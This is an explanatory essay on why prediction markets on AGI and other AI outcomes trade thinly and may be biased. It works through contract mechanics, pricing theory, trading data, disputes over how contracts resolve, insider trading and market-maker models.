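# Markets on advanced AI outcomes: why they may be thin and biased, and how to subsidize them

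## What a market on an AI outcome is and how its price is read

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on future events. A basic contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. Most people read a price of $0.30 as a 30% chance that the event will happen. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges in the US, takes a similar view. In a proposal on prediction markets, the CFTC (2026) repeated its 2008 description of them as "information aggregation vehicles", whose prices reflect traders' combined beliefs.

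Some of these contracts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning a machine as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Their prices attract attention because they put a single, constantly updated number on a question experts disagree about. But AGI contracts trade little and can run for years, and there are reasons to suspect that their prices differ from what traders believe. A sponsor can pay to improve such a market, but whether the money helps depends on what is wrong with the price.

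### One contract, from purchase to payout

The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists a contract from Kalshi, a US exchange, called "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", certified on January 5, 2024. The contract has several versions with different deadlines. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare offers the series, at one point showed 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The before-2030 version resolves Yes if OpenAI announces by December 31, 2029 that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI itself is the source for the outcome.

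At 44%, a Yes share costs $0.44 before fees. If the announcement comes by the deadline, the buyer collects $1, a profit of $0.56. Otherwise the buyer loses the $0.44. Another trader takes the other side, paying $0.56 for a No share that returns $1 if there is no announcement by the deadline. The two payments add up to the $1 that the winner collects. Polymarket, the other large exchange, also creates shares this way. It can match an order for Yes at $0.60 with an order for No at $0.40, then convert the combined $1 into one Yes token and one No token.

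Each new pair of Yes and No contracts adds to the open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. Volume also counts trades in which one holder sells to the next, so a contract can have high volume and little open interest. Yes and No holders may also wait different lengths of time to be paid. Under Kalshi's terms for one AI contract, the contract expires early if the event happens, so a correct Yes holder can collect early, while a correct No holder has to wait until the end of the full term or sell.

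Traders buy and sell through an order book, a list of standing offers. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best bid for Yes is $0.71, for 75,000 contracts, and the best ask is $0.74, for 5,010. The same orders appear on the No side, since a bid of $0.71 for Yes is also an offer to sell No at $0.29. The gap between bid and ask, here three cents, is called the spread, and a trader who buys a contract at $0.74 and immediately sells it at $0.71 loses that amount.

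The percentage Polymarket displays is the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, or the last traded price if the spread is wider than $0.10, so traders usually can't buy or sell at that price. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion. A Yes share in that outcome cost 11.1 cents and a No share 96.8 cents. Someone who believed the true chance was anywhere between about 3% and 11% had no reason to buy either, so the displayed 7% is less precise than it looks.

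Resolving a market means deciding what happened, once the event occurs or the date arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column by the writer Scott Alexander, a Kalshi staff member decides, while Polymarket relies on holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who stake their tokens on a vote and forfeit them if their side loses. Disputes are common enough to have produced their own slang. One Polymarket contract was on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, and its rules defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over some part of the country. In January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but the contract resolved No. Alexander thinks that in this and similar cases the procedure nearly always worked and the wording was ambiguous.

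### Why the contract asks about an announcement

AGI is harder to define than an invasion. A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI*, quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". To settle a bet on that definition, someone would first have to list the work, choose the humans for comparison and decide what counts as outperforming them. Traders who stood to lose money would contest each of these decisions.

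Contract writers therefore pick an event that an outsider can check, such as an announcement or a test score. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025) includes a Kalshi contract on whether any AI model will pass a given score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

Traders then price the stand-in, which could happen without AGI or fail to happen even if AGI arrives. On another Manifold page, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one trader argued that OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI; another replied that it only had to make the claim. A company might claim AGI early for the publicity. It might also have commercial reasons for delay or haste, since under the structure OpenAI had described, its licenses to Microsoft did not cover AGI. An accurate price for OpenAI claiming AGI by 2030 could therefore be well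 above or below an accurate price for AGI arriving by then. The Information, a technology news outlet, once reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. These figures are compatible, because the first is for an announcement within a year and the second is for the arrival of AGI itself.

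### Real money, play money and no market at all

Kalshi and Polymarket take real money. Manifold uses play money and, unlike those two large exchanges, lets its users write the questions, according to an essay by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus (Asterisk, 2026). Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and combines them. It is not a market, because it has no shares or price and its users don't trade with each other.

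Forecasters who have no bet to lose need another reason to be honest. The standard solution is a proper scoring rule, a formula for awarding money or points under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really think. The simplest example is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If someone thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date, reporting 30% gives them the lowest expected penalty, 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 50% raises it to 0.25, and reporting zero raises it to 0.30.

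Asterisk's analysis of several thousand Kalshi and Polymarket contracts could not test whether real money improves forecasts, because too few of the questions overlapped with those on Manifold and Metaculus. The essay concludes that the big exchanges have not shown that their forecasts are better.

### When a price equals a probability

The usual argument that prices track probabilities is that traders can profit when they don't. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's introductory FAQ, a well-founded forecast gives an election result a 90% chance, but the share costs $0.30. Anyone who trusts the forecast can expect to triple their money, so they buy, which pushes the price up until it reaches $0.90.

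The argument holds only if someone knows better, has the money to trade, and finds the profit worth the effort. The FAQ gives a counterexample from a small exchange called Futuur, where traders were only 75% sure that humans would not reach Mars by 2024, while Alexander was practically certain. The market held only about $100, so correcting the price meant tying up that sum for a year to earn about $33, with a real chance that the site would fail in the meantime. Neither Alexander nor anyone else corrected it. The FAQ names AGI in 2050 as another question where correcting an error would pay less than owning stocks.

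Even without these obstacles, the price need not equal the traders' average belief. Charles Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006) analyzes traders who care only about expected profit, hold differing beliefs and are each too small to move the price. In the simplest version, they all have the same budget, and each spends all of it on Yes if their probability is above the price, or on No if it is below. At a price p, a dollar buys 1/p Yes shares or 1/(1 − p) No shares. Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so if f is the fraction of traders who choose Yes, then f/p must equal (1 − f)/(1 − p), which is true only when f = p.

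For the AGI contract at $0.44, this result means that 44% of traders think the chance is higher than 44% and the other 56% think it is lower. The price gives no further information about their beliefs. The average belief could be as low as about 19% (0.44 × 0.44), if the 44% believe the chance is just above the price and everyone else believes it is zero. It could be as high as about 69% (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.44), if the 44% are certain of an announcement and everyone else believes the chance is just below the price. In general, at a price of p, the average belief lies between p² and 2p − p², and the price is the midpoint of that range.

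That interval is wide, and the result caused some alarm when it first circulated. Marginal Revolution's *The Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), a post on an economics blog, applied it to a contract on George W. Bush's re-election that was trading at 70. A follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), called the issue a red herring because supporters of these markets claim that the price predicts the event well, not that it equals the mean belief, and Manski had offered no better way of combining what people know. This reply works for elections, where prices can be checked against a long record of results. It helps less with AGI, where no such record exists and the case for trusting the price rests largely on what can be inferred from it about traders' beliefs.

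Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, dropped the assumption that people bet everything they have. Their central case uses logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person and losing everything is infinitely bad. At price p, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability of Yes is q buys w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) Yes shares, where a negative number means No shares. The market clears when these purchases sum to zero across all traders, so the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

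An example with two traders shows how wealth affects the price. Ana has $300 and thinks the chance of an announcement is 40%. Ben has $100 and thinks it is 80%. The average of their beliefs, weighted by money, gives a price of (300 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.80)/400, or $0.50. At that price Ben wants 100 × 0.30/0.25 = 120 Yes shares and Ana wants 300 × 0.10/0.25 = 120 No shares, so they trade, and each puts in $60. The unweighted average of their beliefs is 60%, ten points above the price. If their bank balances were swapped and their beliefs stayed the same, the price would be $0.70.

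The price also depends on traders' attitudes to risk. If Ana and Ben cared only about expected profit, as Manski's traders do, Ben would stake the full $100, and Ana has more than enough money to take the other side at any price above $0.40. The price would settle at $0.40, which is Ana's opinion. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* covers a broad class of models beyond the logarithmic one and finds that prices are usually close to mean beliefs, with the gap depending on how cautious traders are and how their beliefs are distributed. That seems a fair default assumption for a busy market with many participants, but when there are only a handful, the opinion of whoever has the most money can dominate the price.

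### Who takes the other side

All of this assumes that people trade. Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in the magazine Works in Progress that they mostly do not, and that regulation is not the main reason. In the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Why prediction markets are not popular* (2024), they write that there is "little natural demand" for these contracts. They sort market participants into savers, who want to build wealth, gamblers, who want excitement, and skilled traders, who want to profit from knowing more than others. The skilled traders make prices accurate, but their profits have to come from someone else. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the same point by comparing skilled traders to sharks that need minnows to eat.

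An AGI contract that takes years to resolve offers savers little return. A Yes share and a No share together pay $1, minus fees, however long their owners wait, whereas a share of stock is a claim on a business that may grow. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a contract priced at $0.50 that has a 60% true chance of paying out. The expected gain is ten cents whether the contract resolves tomorrow or in five years, and over five years the same money in a diversified portfolio might have grown by half.

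Gamblers like quick results, and sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume by Asterisk's count. Gamblers will also bet on AI. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million within a week. But bets on a model release settle soon, unlike bets with a 2029 deadline.

The remaining group is hedgers, who would lose from an event and buy the contract as insurance. The pessimistic case is weaker for them. My Awesome Newsletter's *Response to "Why prediction markets aren’t popular"* (2024) objects that derivatives on the weather and on stock-market volatility have the same supposed defects, yet both have successful markets. Kalshi is also trying to serve hedgers. The Information's *How Kalshi Is Spinning Up New Markets for Big Investors* reported in November 2026 that the exchange was designing contracts to help funds and companies protect against losses,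 and Gouker (2026), in *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer ‘Insurance’ Business With Kalshi Cover*, described an insurance-like product for consumers that began with weather and concerts.

Whether the OpenAI contract can work as insurance is less clear. A rained-out concert costs its ticket holders a known sum on a known day, but a translator could lose income to AI years before or after OpenAI announces anything, so the contract might pay nothing when the translator needs the money. A contract tied to employment in a particular trade would fit better, but someone would have to write it and others would have to take the opposite side.

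### Thin prices and biased prices

People who complain about AGI contracts often conflate thin markets with biased prices. A market is thin when it has so few standing offers that a small trade moves the price a long way. A price is biased when it differs from traders' beliefs in a predictable direction.

A market can be thin without being biased. Alexander once spent $200 of Manifold's play money to push the price of a very unlikely event from 5% to 95%, and other users brought it back to 5% within an hour. An AGI contract could behave the same way. Suppose its traders believe on average that the chance is 30%, and the order book holds one bid for 50 Yes shares at $0.20, one ask for 50 at $0.40, and the next ask at $0.55. The midpoint is $0.30, which matches the traders' average belief. Then somebody spends $20 to buy all 50 shares offered at $0.40. The spread is now $0.35, so under its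 display rule Polymarket shows the price of the last trade, 40%. The error is large, but the next trader is as likely to push the price down as up.

PredictIt, an older American site, is biased but not thinly traded. Many of its users bet on Hillary Clinton in 2016, lost and left, and by Alexander's account its prices have leaned slightly conservative ever since. Correcting this bias would take around $85,000, but the site's agreement with US regulators capped each bettor at $850, so no single bettor could move the price much. Alexander made a few hundred dollars every election year by betting against the bias, which persisted.

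The difference between a thin market and a biased one matters to anyone paying for a remedy. More standing offers would have stopped the $20 trade from moving the AGI price by ten points, but on PredictIt they would only have made the biased price harder to move. Thinness is also easier for an outsider to detect, because anyone can see it in the order book. Detecting bias requires comparing prices with a record of traders' beliefs or, less directly, with the outcomes of many resolved contracts. Asterisk compared prices with outcomes and found that higher volume went with greater accuracy in contracts lasting 90 days or more, about a quarter of its sample, but found no statistically significant link in shorter ones.

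## Trading records of AI contracts

By June 2026, Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 had drawn about $78,000 in trades. Struct, a site that compiles Polymarket's trading data, counted 504 accounts that had traded it, or about $155 per account. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month had drawn $1.82 million, 23 times as much.

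### Eleven trades in six days

Struct's list of the latest trades in the AGI contract goes back six days and includes only 11 trades, for about 330 shares in all. Ten accounts took part, but every trade had one of the same two accounts on one side. One of the two sold Yes shares at 13 cents. The other sold No shares at 88 cents, which is the same as bidding 12 cents for Yes.

That implies a spread of one cent, or about 8% of the price of a 13-cent share. This narrow spread depended on two accounts that were selling their holdings, and if either had stopped, the next offer could have been much further away. Struct put the contract's liquidity, a measure of the money behind standing offers, at $9,139.

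None of the 11 trades added to open interest. In six, one holder sold to another trader. In the other five, a Yes holder and a No holder both sold, so Polymarket could cancel each pair of shares and return the $1 behind it. Those five trades reduced open interest by about 186 pairs.

With so little trading, it is hard to tell whether a price reflects traders' current views or is just out of date. The 11% to 15% that The Information reported for an announcement during 2026 was from December 2025. In early June, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* still showed 12% for Polymarket's contract, with 211 days to go. The price of a contract with a deadline would normally fall as the time left for the event shrinks. If a 13% chance had been spread evenly over 2026, about 7% would have been left by June. Traders may have decided that an announcement in the second half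 of the year had become more likely, or perhaps hardly anyone was updating the price.

The 2025 version drew more trading. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, 1,000 accounts traded $358,000 on it over its life, and its last Yes shares sold for a tenth of a cent. Struct counted $78,000 traded on the 2026 contract when it still had half a year to run.

### What the short-dated contracts attract

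The table compares the AGI contract with others on Polymarket. The June figures come from Struct, and the November figure for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) comes from Polymarket.

| Contract | Figures from | Amount traded | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | June 2026 | $78,000 | Yes about 12% |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June | June 2026 | $1,820,000 | Yes 85% |
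| Alibaba has the best model at the end of June | June 2026 | $634,000 | No 100% |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 by June 15 | June 2026 | $225,000 | No 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking is the best model on June 13 | June 2026 | $51,500 | Yes 83% |
| Anthropic's IPO valuation, eight outcomes | November 2026 | $319,365 | 66% for the leading range |

Even the contract on Alibaba, which traders had almost ruled out, drew eight times as much money as the one on AGI. This comparison probably exaggerates the usual gap, because Struct displays the other June contracts alongside the AGI contract, and a data site has good reason to display heavily traded ones. The contract on a single day's best model traded less than the AGI contract did.

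The long wait for a payout, the standard explanation for thin AGI markets, can't fully explain the thin trading here. In June, the Polymarket contract had less than seven months left, while Kalshi's deadline was in 2029. The supply of news may also matter. A trader who follows model releases gets rumors, test scores and launch dates to trade on almost every week, but months can pass without new evidence about whether OpenAI will announce AGI.

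The IPO contract attracted four times as much trading in 11 weeks, even though its end date was December 2027. However, its traders had reason to expect it to resolve earlier, because Polymarket's page mentioned investor presentations planned for mid-November.

The IPO contract had more volume but was still not cheap to trade. A Yes share in the leading range, $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, cost 68.3 cents, and a No share cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at that price is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, so the spread was 5.6 cents, again about 8% of the price. A sponsor checking whether a market is working should therefore look at the standing offers as well as the volume.

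### Three deadlines in the wrong order

Kalshi runs one series of contracts on an AGI announcement by OpenAI and another on an announcement by any company. Each series has several deadlines, so its prices can be checked for consistency. An announcement made by 2029 also counts as one made by 2030, so a contract with a later deadline should never have a lower price.

The prices that Solflare displayed for the OpenAI series pass this test, at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. They are also consistent with a roughly constant chance of an announcement each year. If there is no announcement before 2027, which has an 85% chance, the chance of one during 2027 is 11/85, or about 13%. If there is none in 2027 either, the chance over the next two years is 18/74, or 24%, which is again about 13% a year. Someone who had no idea which year was most likely, and assumed the same chance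 every year, would produce almost exactly these prices.

On April 21, 2026, Kalshi's prices were 62 cents for AGI before 2029, 58 cents before 2030 and 62 cents before 2031. These prices are inconsistent because the first two, read as probabilities, imply a chance of minus 4% that AGI is announced during 2029.

At those prices, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit of at least 4 cents by buying Yes on the 2030 deadline for 58 cents and No on the 2029 deadline for 38 cents. The two shares together cost 96 cents, and at least one of them must pay $1. The Yes share pays if the announcement comes before 2029, the No share pays if it comes in 2030 or later or never comes, and both pay if it comes during 2029.

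But nobody could trade at those prices. The best standing offers were as follows.

| Deadline | Price shown | Best bid for Yes | Best ask for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 62¢ | 56¢ | 65¢ |
| Before 2030 | 58¢ | 54¢ | 62¢ |
| Before 2031 | 62¢ | 62¢ | 65¢ |

A Yes share on the 2030 deadline actually cost 62 cents. The best bid for Yes on the 2029 deadline was 56 cents, so a No share cost 44 cents. The pair therefore cost $1.06, and instead of making a certain profit of 4 cents, a buyer would lose 6 cents unless the announcement came during 2029.

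| When the announcement comes | The pair pays | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | $1 | −$0.06 |
| During 2029 | $2 | +$0.94 |
| In 2030 or later, or never | $1 | −$0.06 |

In effect, the pair was a bet on 2029 that cost 6 cents and paid $1 if it won. Someone who gave that year a 10% chance might have bought it, but they would have been betting on their opinion about AGI, not correcting the prices without risk. The reverse trade would have lost at least 11 cents, because buying Yes on the 2029 deadline at 65 cents and No on the 2030 deadline at 46 cents would have cost $1.11 and returned at most $1.

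The offers were consistent with sensible beliefs. A trader who put the three chances at 58%, 60% and 63% would have had no reason to accept any of the offers. Only the single figures on display contradicted each other, and people quote those figures as the market's forecast about AGI.

A trader could have tried to get better prices by posting offers and waiting. Suppose the trader bids 55 cents for Yes on the 2030 deadline and offers to sell Yes on the 2029 deadline at 64 cents. If other people accept both offers, the pair costs 91 cents and returns at least $1. If they accept only one, the trader holds an ordinary bet on AGI, possibly against someone who has just heard some news. Even the 4-cent profit apparently available at the displayed prices might not have arrived until the end of 2028, which would be a return of about 1.5% a year before fees and any interest on the position.

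Ordinary buyers could have corrected the order of the prices without any such scheme. Yes on the 2029 deadline cost 65 cents, while Yes on the 2030 deadline cost 62 and would pay in all the same cases and more. Anyone optimistic about AGI should have bought the later one, pushing its price up. Similarly, a pessimist should have preferred No on the 2029 deadline at 44 cents to No on the 2030 deadline at 46. A thin market lacks the steady flow of such buyers that would put the prices back in order.

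### What counts as an announcement

Even a busy, coherent market on these contracts would forecast what a company says. In an extreme example, Kalshi (2024) filed a contract on whether anyone would mention existential risk from AI at a White House briefing. A mention could trigger a payout even in a year when the danger fell.

OpenAI's commercial reasons for announcing AGI, or for holding back, changed in 2026. The programmer Simon Willison has traced the history of the clause that gave a declaration of AGI legal force in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. Under the 2025 version, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said that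 the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, but in April they ended the arrangement.

The change had opposing effects for someone holding an AGI contract. OpenAI no longer had a contractual reason to formally declare AGI, but its executives could now talk about having it without setting off a dispute with their largest partner, and they went on to do so.

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

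A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman reportedly answered that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this account from the technology site The New Stack and concludes that AGI had become a marketing term.

Others at OpenAI had been making similar remarks. A month earlier, the company's chief futurist had suggested in an interview, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), that society might already have entered an AGI era. In mid-September, Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) reported that Brockman had repeated the point in an interview with the investment firm a16z. In between, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a post on OpenAI's website, much more cautiously described Astra as "a major step forward in AI capability".

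Whether OpenAI counts as having announced AGI depends on the contract. The Manifold question about 2025 required only that OpenAI or a top executive claim to have achieved AGI, and it named Brockman as an example. If he had made his September remarks in 2025, Yes holders would have had a strong case. Kalshi's rule is stricter because the announcement must come from OpenAI itself. Brockman's remarks are weak evidence of that, since he stated a personal belief and avoided calling it a formal declaration.

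Polymarket's rule falls between the two. It requires OpenAI or "an official representative" to announce that the company has created AGI. A Yes holder could argue that Brockman, as OpenAI's president speaking at its own launch briefing, was clearly an official representative. A No holder could reply that he described a feeling and declined to make an announcement.

Polymarket's rule also allows for "a consensus of credible reporting", but the press coverage would not clearly settle the argument. The headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) favors Yes, while Fried's account of an executive leaving the question to users favors No. In June, ClearMarket had criticized the rule for relying on several sources without a way to break a tie between them. UMA token holders would decide the outcome in a dispute.

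Alexander's column records the slang "rulescuck" for a trader caught like this, who makes an otherwise good prediction but loses on a technicality. This risk affects the price long before any dispute. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 4% chance of a formal announcement by the deadline and a 20% chance of a vague one like Brockman's, and expects voters to accept a vague one 40% of the time. A Yes share is then worth 4 + (0.20 × 40) = 12 cents to that trader. It is worth the same to another trader who sees a 12% chance of a formal announcement and no chance of a vague one. Their views can't be told apart from a price of 12 cents, even though the first trader thinks a formal announcement is only a third as likely as the second does.

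Subsidizing more standing offers would not fix this problem, which is unrelated to thin trading, but better drafting might. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* reported in August 2026 that Kalshi had built an AI agent partly to address problems with the wording of its contracts. An agent could catch a missing tie-break rule, but it could not give "AGI" a precise meaning.

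### Traders who may already know

Another weakness of a contract on a company's announcement is that some people at the company know the answer in advance. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for trading on such knowledge. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, the company's chief executive of applications, told staff that the employee had used confidential OpenAI information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". A spokesperson confirmed that company policy forbids this. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell which contracts were involved or how much the employee made.

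The evidence of wider insider trading is circumstantial. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, where anyone can follow an account, known as a wallet, without knowing who owns it. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, examined bets on OpenAI made since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, based on each wallet's age, its other trades and the size of the bet. The flagged bets concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

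In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, a new wallet bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the correct outcome. Matt Saincome, who runs Unusual Whales, said that so many new wallets making the same bet raised "a real question" about a leak.

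The bets raise the question of insider trading, but the pattern could have other causes. One person can open 13 wallets, so the number of wallets is not the number of insiders. New customers also arrive when a launch is in the news, and some of them guess correctly. A better test would compare the new wallets that bet on the right date with those that bet just as heavily on a wrong one. If the losing group were nearly as large, the winners would look much less suspicious. OpenAI has not publicly linked any of the 77 positions to the employee it dismissed.

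The bets before the release of GPT-5.2 are in the same category. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, The Information reported that a handful of accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. The company released it on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The timing is consistent with either a leak or a well-informed guess, and no one has publicly identified the owners. In response to the growing popularity of these sites, more technology companies made sure that their existing bans on trading stocks with confidential information also covered prediction markets.

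The exchanges' attitude has changed too. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that in 2025 Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". But in the week of the OpenAI report, Kalshi banned a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California, accusing both of insider trading. "As a regulated exchange, we ban insider trading," it said. A month earlier, Israel had indicted two people accused of betting with secret military information. These cases showed that exchanges could exclude such traders and that prosecutors could bring criminal charges, though none involved an AI company.

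Coplan's argument has some merit, since an insider who buys pushes the price toward the truth. How much the public benefits depends on the question. Learning a web browser's launch date 40 hours early has little value to anyone except other bettors, but early warning that a company was about to announce AGI could be very valuable.

An insider can currently win little on the AGI contracts. The $309,486 bet before the browser launch is about four times the total traded on Polymarket's 2026 AGI contract by June, so a bet of that size would have taken all the standing offers and drawn attention. A subsidy that added more offers would attract honest traders, but it would also let an insider bet much more before the price moved, at the expense of whoever had posted the offers. People who suspect insider betting demand a wider spread before they will trade.

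## Models of trading against better informed people

A trader who suspects that the other side knows more can ask for a better price or refuse to trade. Milgrom and Stokey proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) that under certain conditions everyone should refuse, even when private news has given them different opinions.

### Why an offer to bet is a warning

The theorem assumes that traders do not enjoy risk and have already made every trade that would benefit all of them, so nobody still needs insurance or has an old disagreement to bet on. Traders also agree on how likely each piece of news would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, as people who start with identical beliefs always do. Finally, the traders' willingness is common knowledge, meaning that each knows that the others accept the deal, knows that the others know this, and so on. When private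 news then arrives, traders who dislike risk will not trade on it, and traders who are indifferent to risk will make only deals that leave them no better off.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the news led to a deal that everyone wanted. Before the news, the same people could have agreed to make that deal if news of this kind came, and to do nothing otherwise. They would all have expected to gain from that agreement, but they had already made every such trade.

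Milgrom and Stokey's example can be recast as an even-money $1 bet on whether an AI company will release a model this month. There are five possible situations inside the company.

| Situation | Probability, with release | Probability, without release | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |

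Carla might bet on a release, and David might bet against it. Carla's sources don't let her distinguish situation 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. David can't distinguish 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the truth is situation 3. Carla knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes a release 67% likely, so she wants to bet on it. David knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes a release 33% likely, so he wants to bet against it.

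Now suppose each of them asks why the other is willing to bet. David would refuse in situation 1, which he can recognize. So if Carla has narrowed it down to 1 or 2 and David accepts, it must be 2, and she should refuse. She also refuses in 5. David can work this out, so he knows that she accepts only in 3 or 4. If he has narrowed it down to 4 or 5 and she accepts, it must be 4, and he should refuse. Both accept only in situation 3, where the bet is a coin toss, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would turn it down.

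People do trade, so some of the assumptions must fail. Some people bet for fun or insurance, and others never ask why anyone is taking the other side. For AGI, the assumption that traders agree on what evidence means looks especially weak. A jump in test scores may convince one trader that AGI is close and another that the tests were too easy, and they can bet against each other even if neither has private information. A new contract also gives people their first chance to bet on old disagreements. If that were the main motive, trading would be heaviest just after listing.

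### What a market maker has to charge

In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) worked out the prices at which a market maker breaks even when some traders know more than it does. Traders arrive one at a time, and each can buy one share at the ask, sell one at the bid, or leave. The market maker can't tell who is informed, and competition keeps its expected profit at zero. The ask therefore equals the chance of Yes given that the next trader buys, and the bid equals the chance given that the next trader sells.

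For a yes/no contract, let π be the chance of Yes before the trade and α the share of traders who know the answer. The rest buy or sell at random. If the answer is Yes, the next trader buys with probability α + (1 − α)/2, which equals (1 + α)/2. If the answer is No, only uninformed traders buy, with probability (1 − α)/2. Bayes' rule then gives:

ask = π(1 + α) / [π(1 + α) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

bid = π(1 − α) / [π(1 − α) + (1 − π)(1 + α)]

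With a prior of 0.30 and 20% of traders informed, the ask is 0.36/0.92, or $0.39, and the bid is 0.24/1.08, or $0.22.

Averages over 1,000 such markets, each with one arriving trader, show why the market maker breaks even. Of the 1,000 traders, 200 are informed, and they buy only when the answer is Yes. That happens 30% of the time, so 60 informed traders buy. Another 400 buyers are uninformed. The market maker loses about 61 cents to each informed buyer, or about $36.50 in all. It earns this back by charging the uninformed buyers about 39 cents for shares worth 30 cents on average.

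If 50% of traders know the answer, the bid falls to 12.5 cents and the ask rises to 56 cents. An uninformed buyer then pays 56 cents for a contract worth 30 cents.

The market maker also learns faster when more traders are informed. Each purchase multiplies its odds of Yes by (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when 20% of traders are informed and 3 when 50% are. Moving the estimate from 30% to above 95% takes ten more purchases than sales in the first case and four more in the second. Glosten and Milgrom found that when informed traders are few, doubling their share roughly doubles the spread and cuts the number of trades needed to reveal what they know by about three quarters.

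Informed traders in these models don't need to be certain. Prices are the same whether 20% of traders know the answer and the rest guess, or no one knows it but every trader picks the right side 60% of the time, so a market maker can lose as much to good forecasters as to a few people with inside information.

### When no price works

Real customers leave when the price gets bad enough, but the uninformed traders in that calculation accept any price, which keeps the market open however many insiders there are. Suppose instead that the most uninformed traders will pay for a Yes share, which is worth 30 cents on average, is spread evenly between zero and 60 cents. Half of them would buy at 30 cents, a quarter at 45 cents and none above 60. If 20% of 1,000 traders are informed, the market maker's results at different asks are as follows.

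| Ask | Uninformed buyers | Profit from them | Loss to informed buyers | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 267 | $26.67 | $36.00 | −$9.33 |
| $0.45 | 200 | $30.00 | $33.00 | −$3.00 |
| $0.50 | 133 | $26.67 | $30.00 | −$3.33 |
| $0.55 | 67 | $16.67 | $27.00 | −$10.33 |

The market maker can't break even at any ask price, because raising the ask reduces its loss to each insider but drives away the uninformed buyers who were covering that loss. If uninformed sellers are sensitive to price in the same way, the market maker can still buy shares at 19.5 cents. Once more than about 42% of traders are informed, it can't break even at any bid price either, and the market closes.

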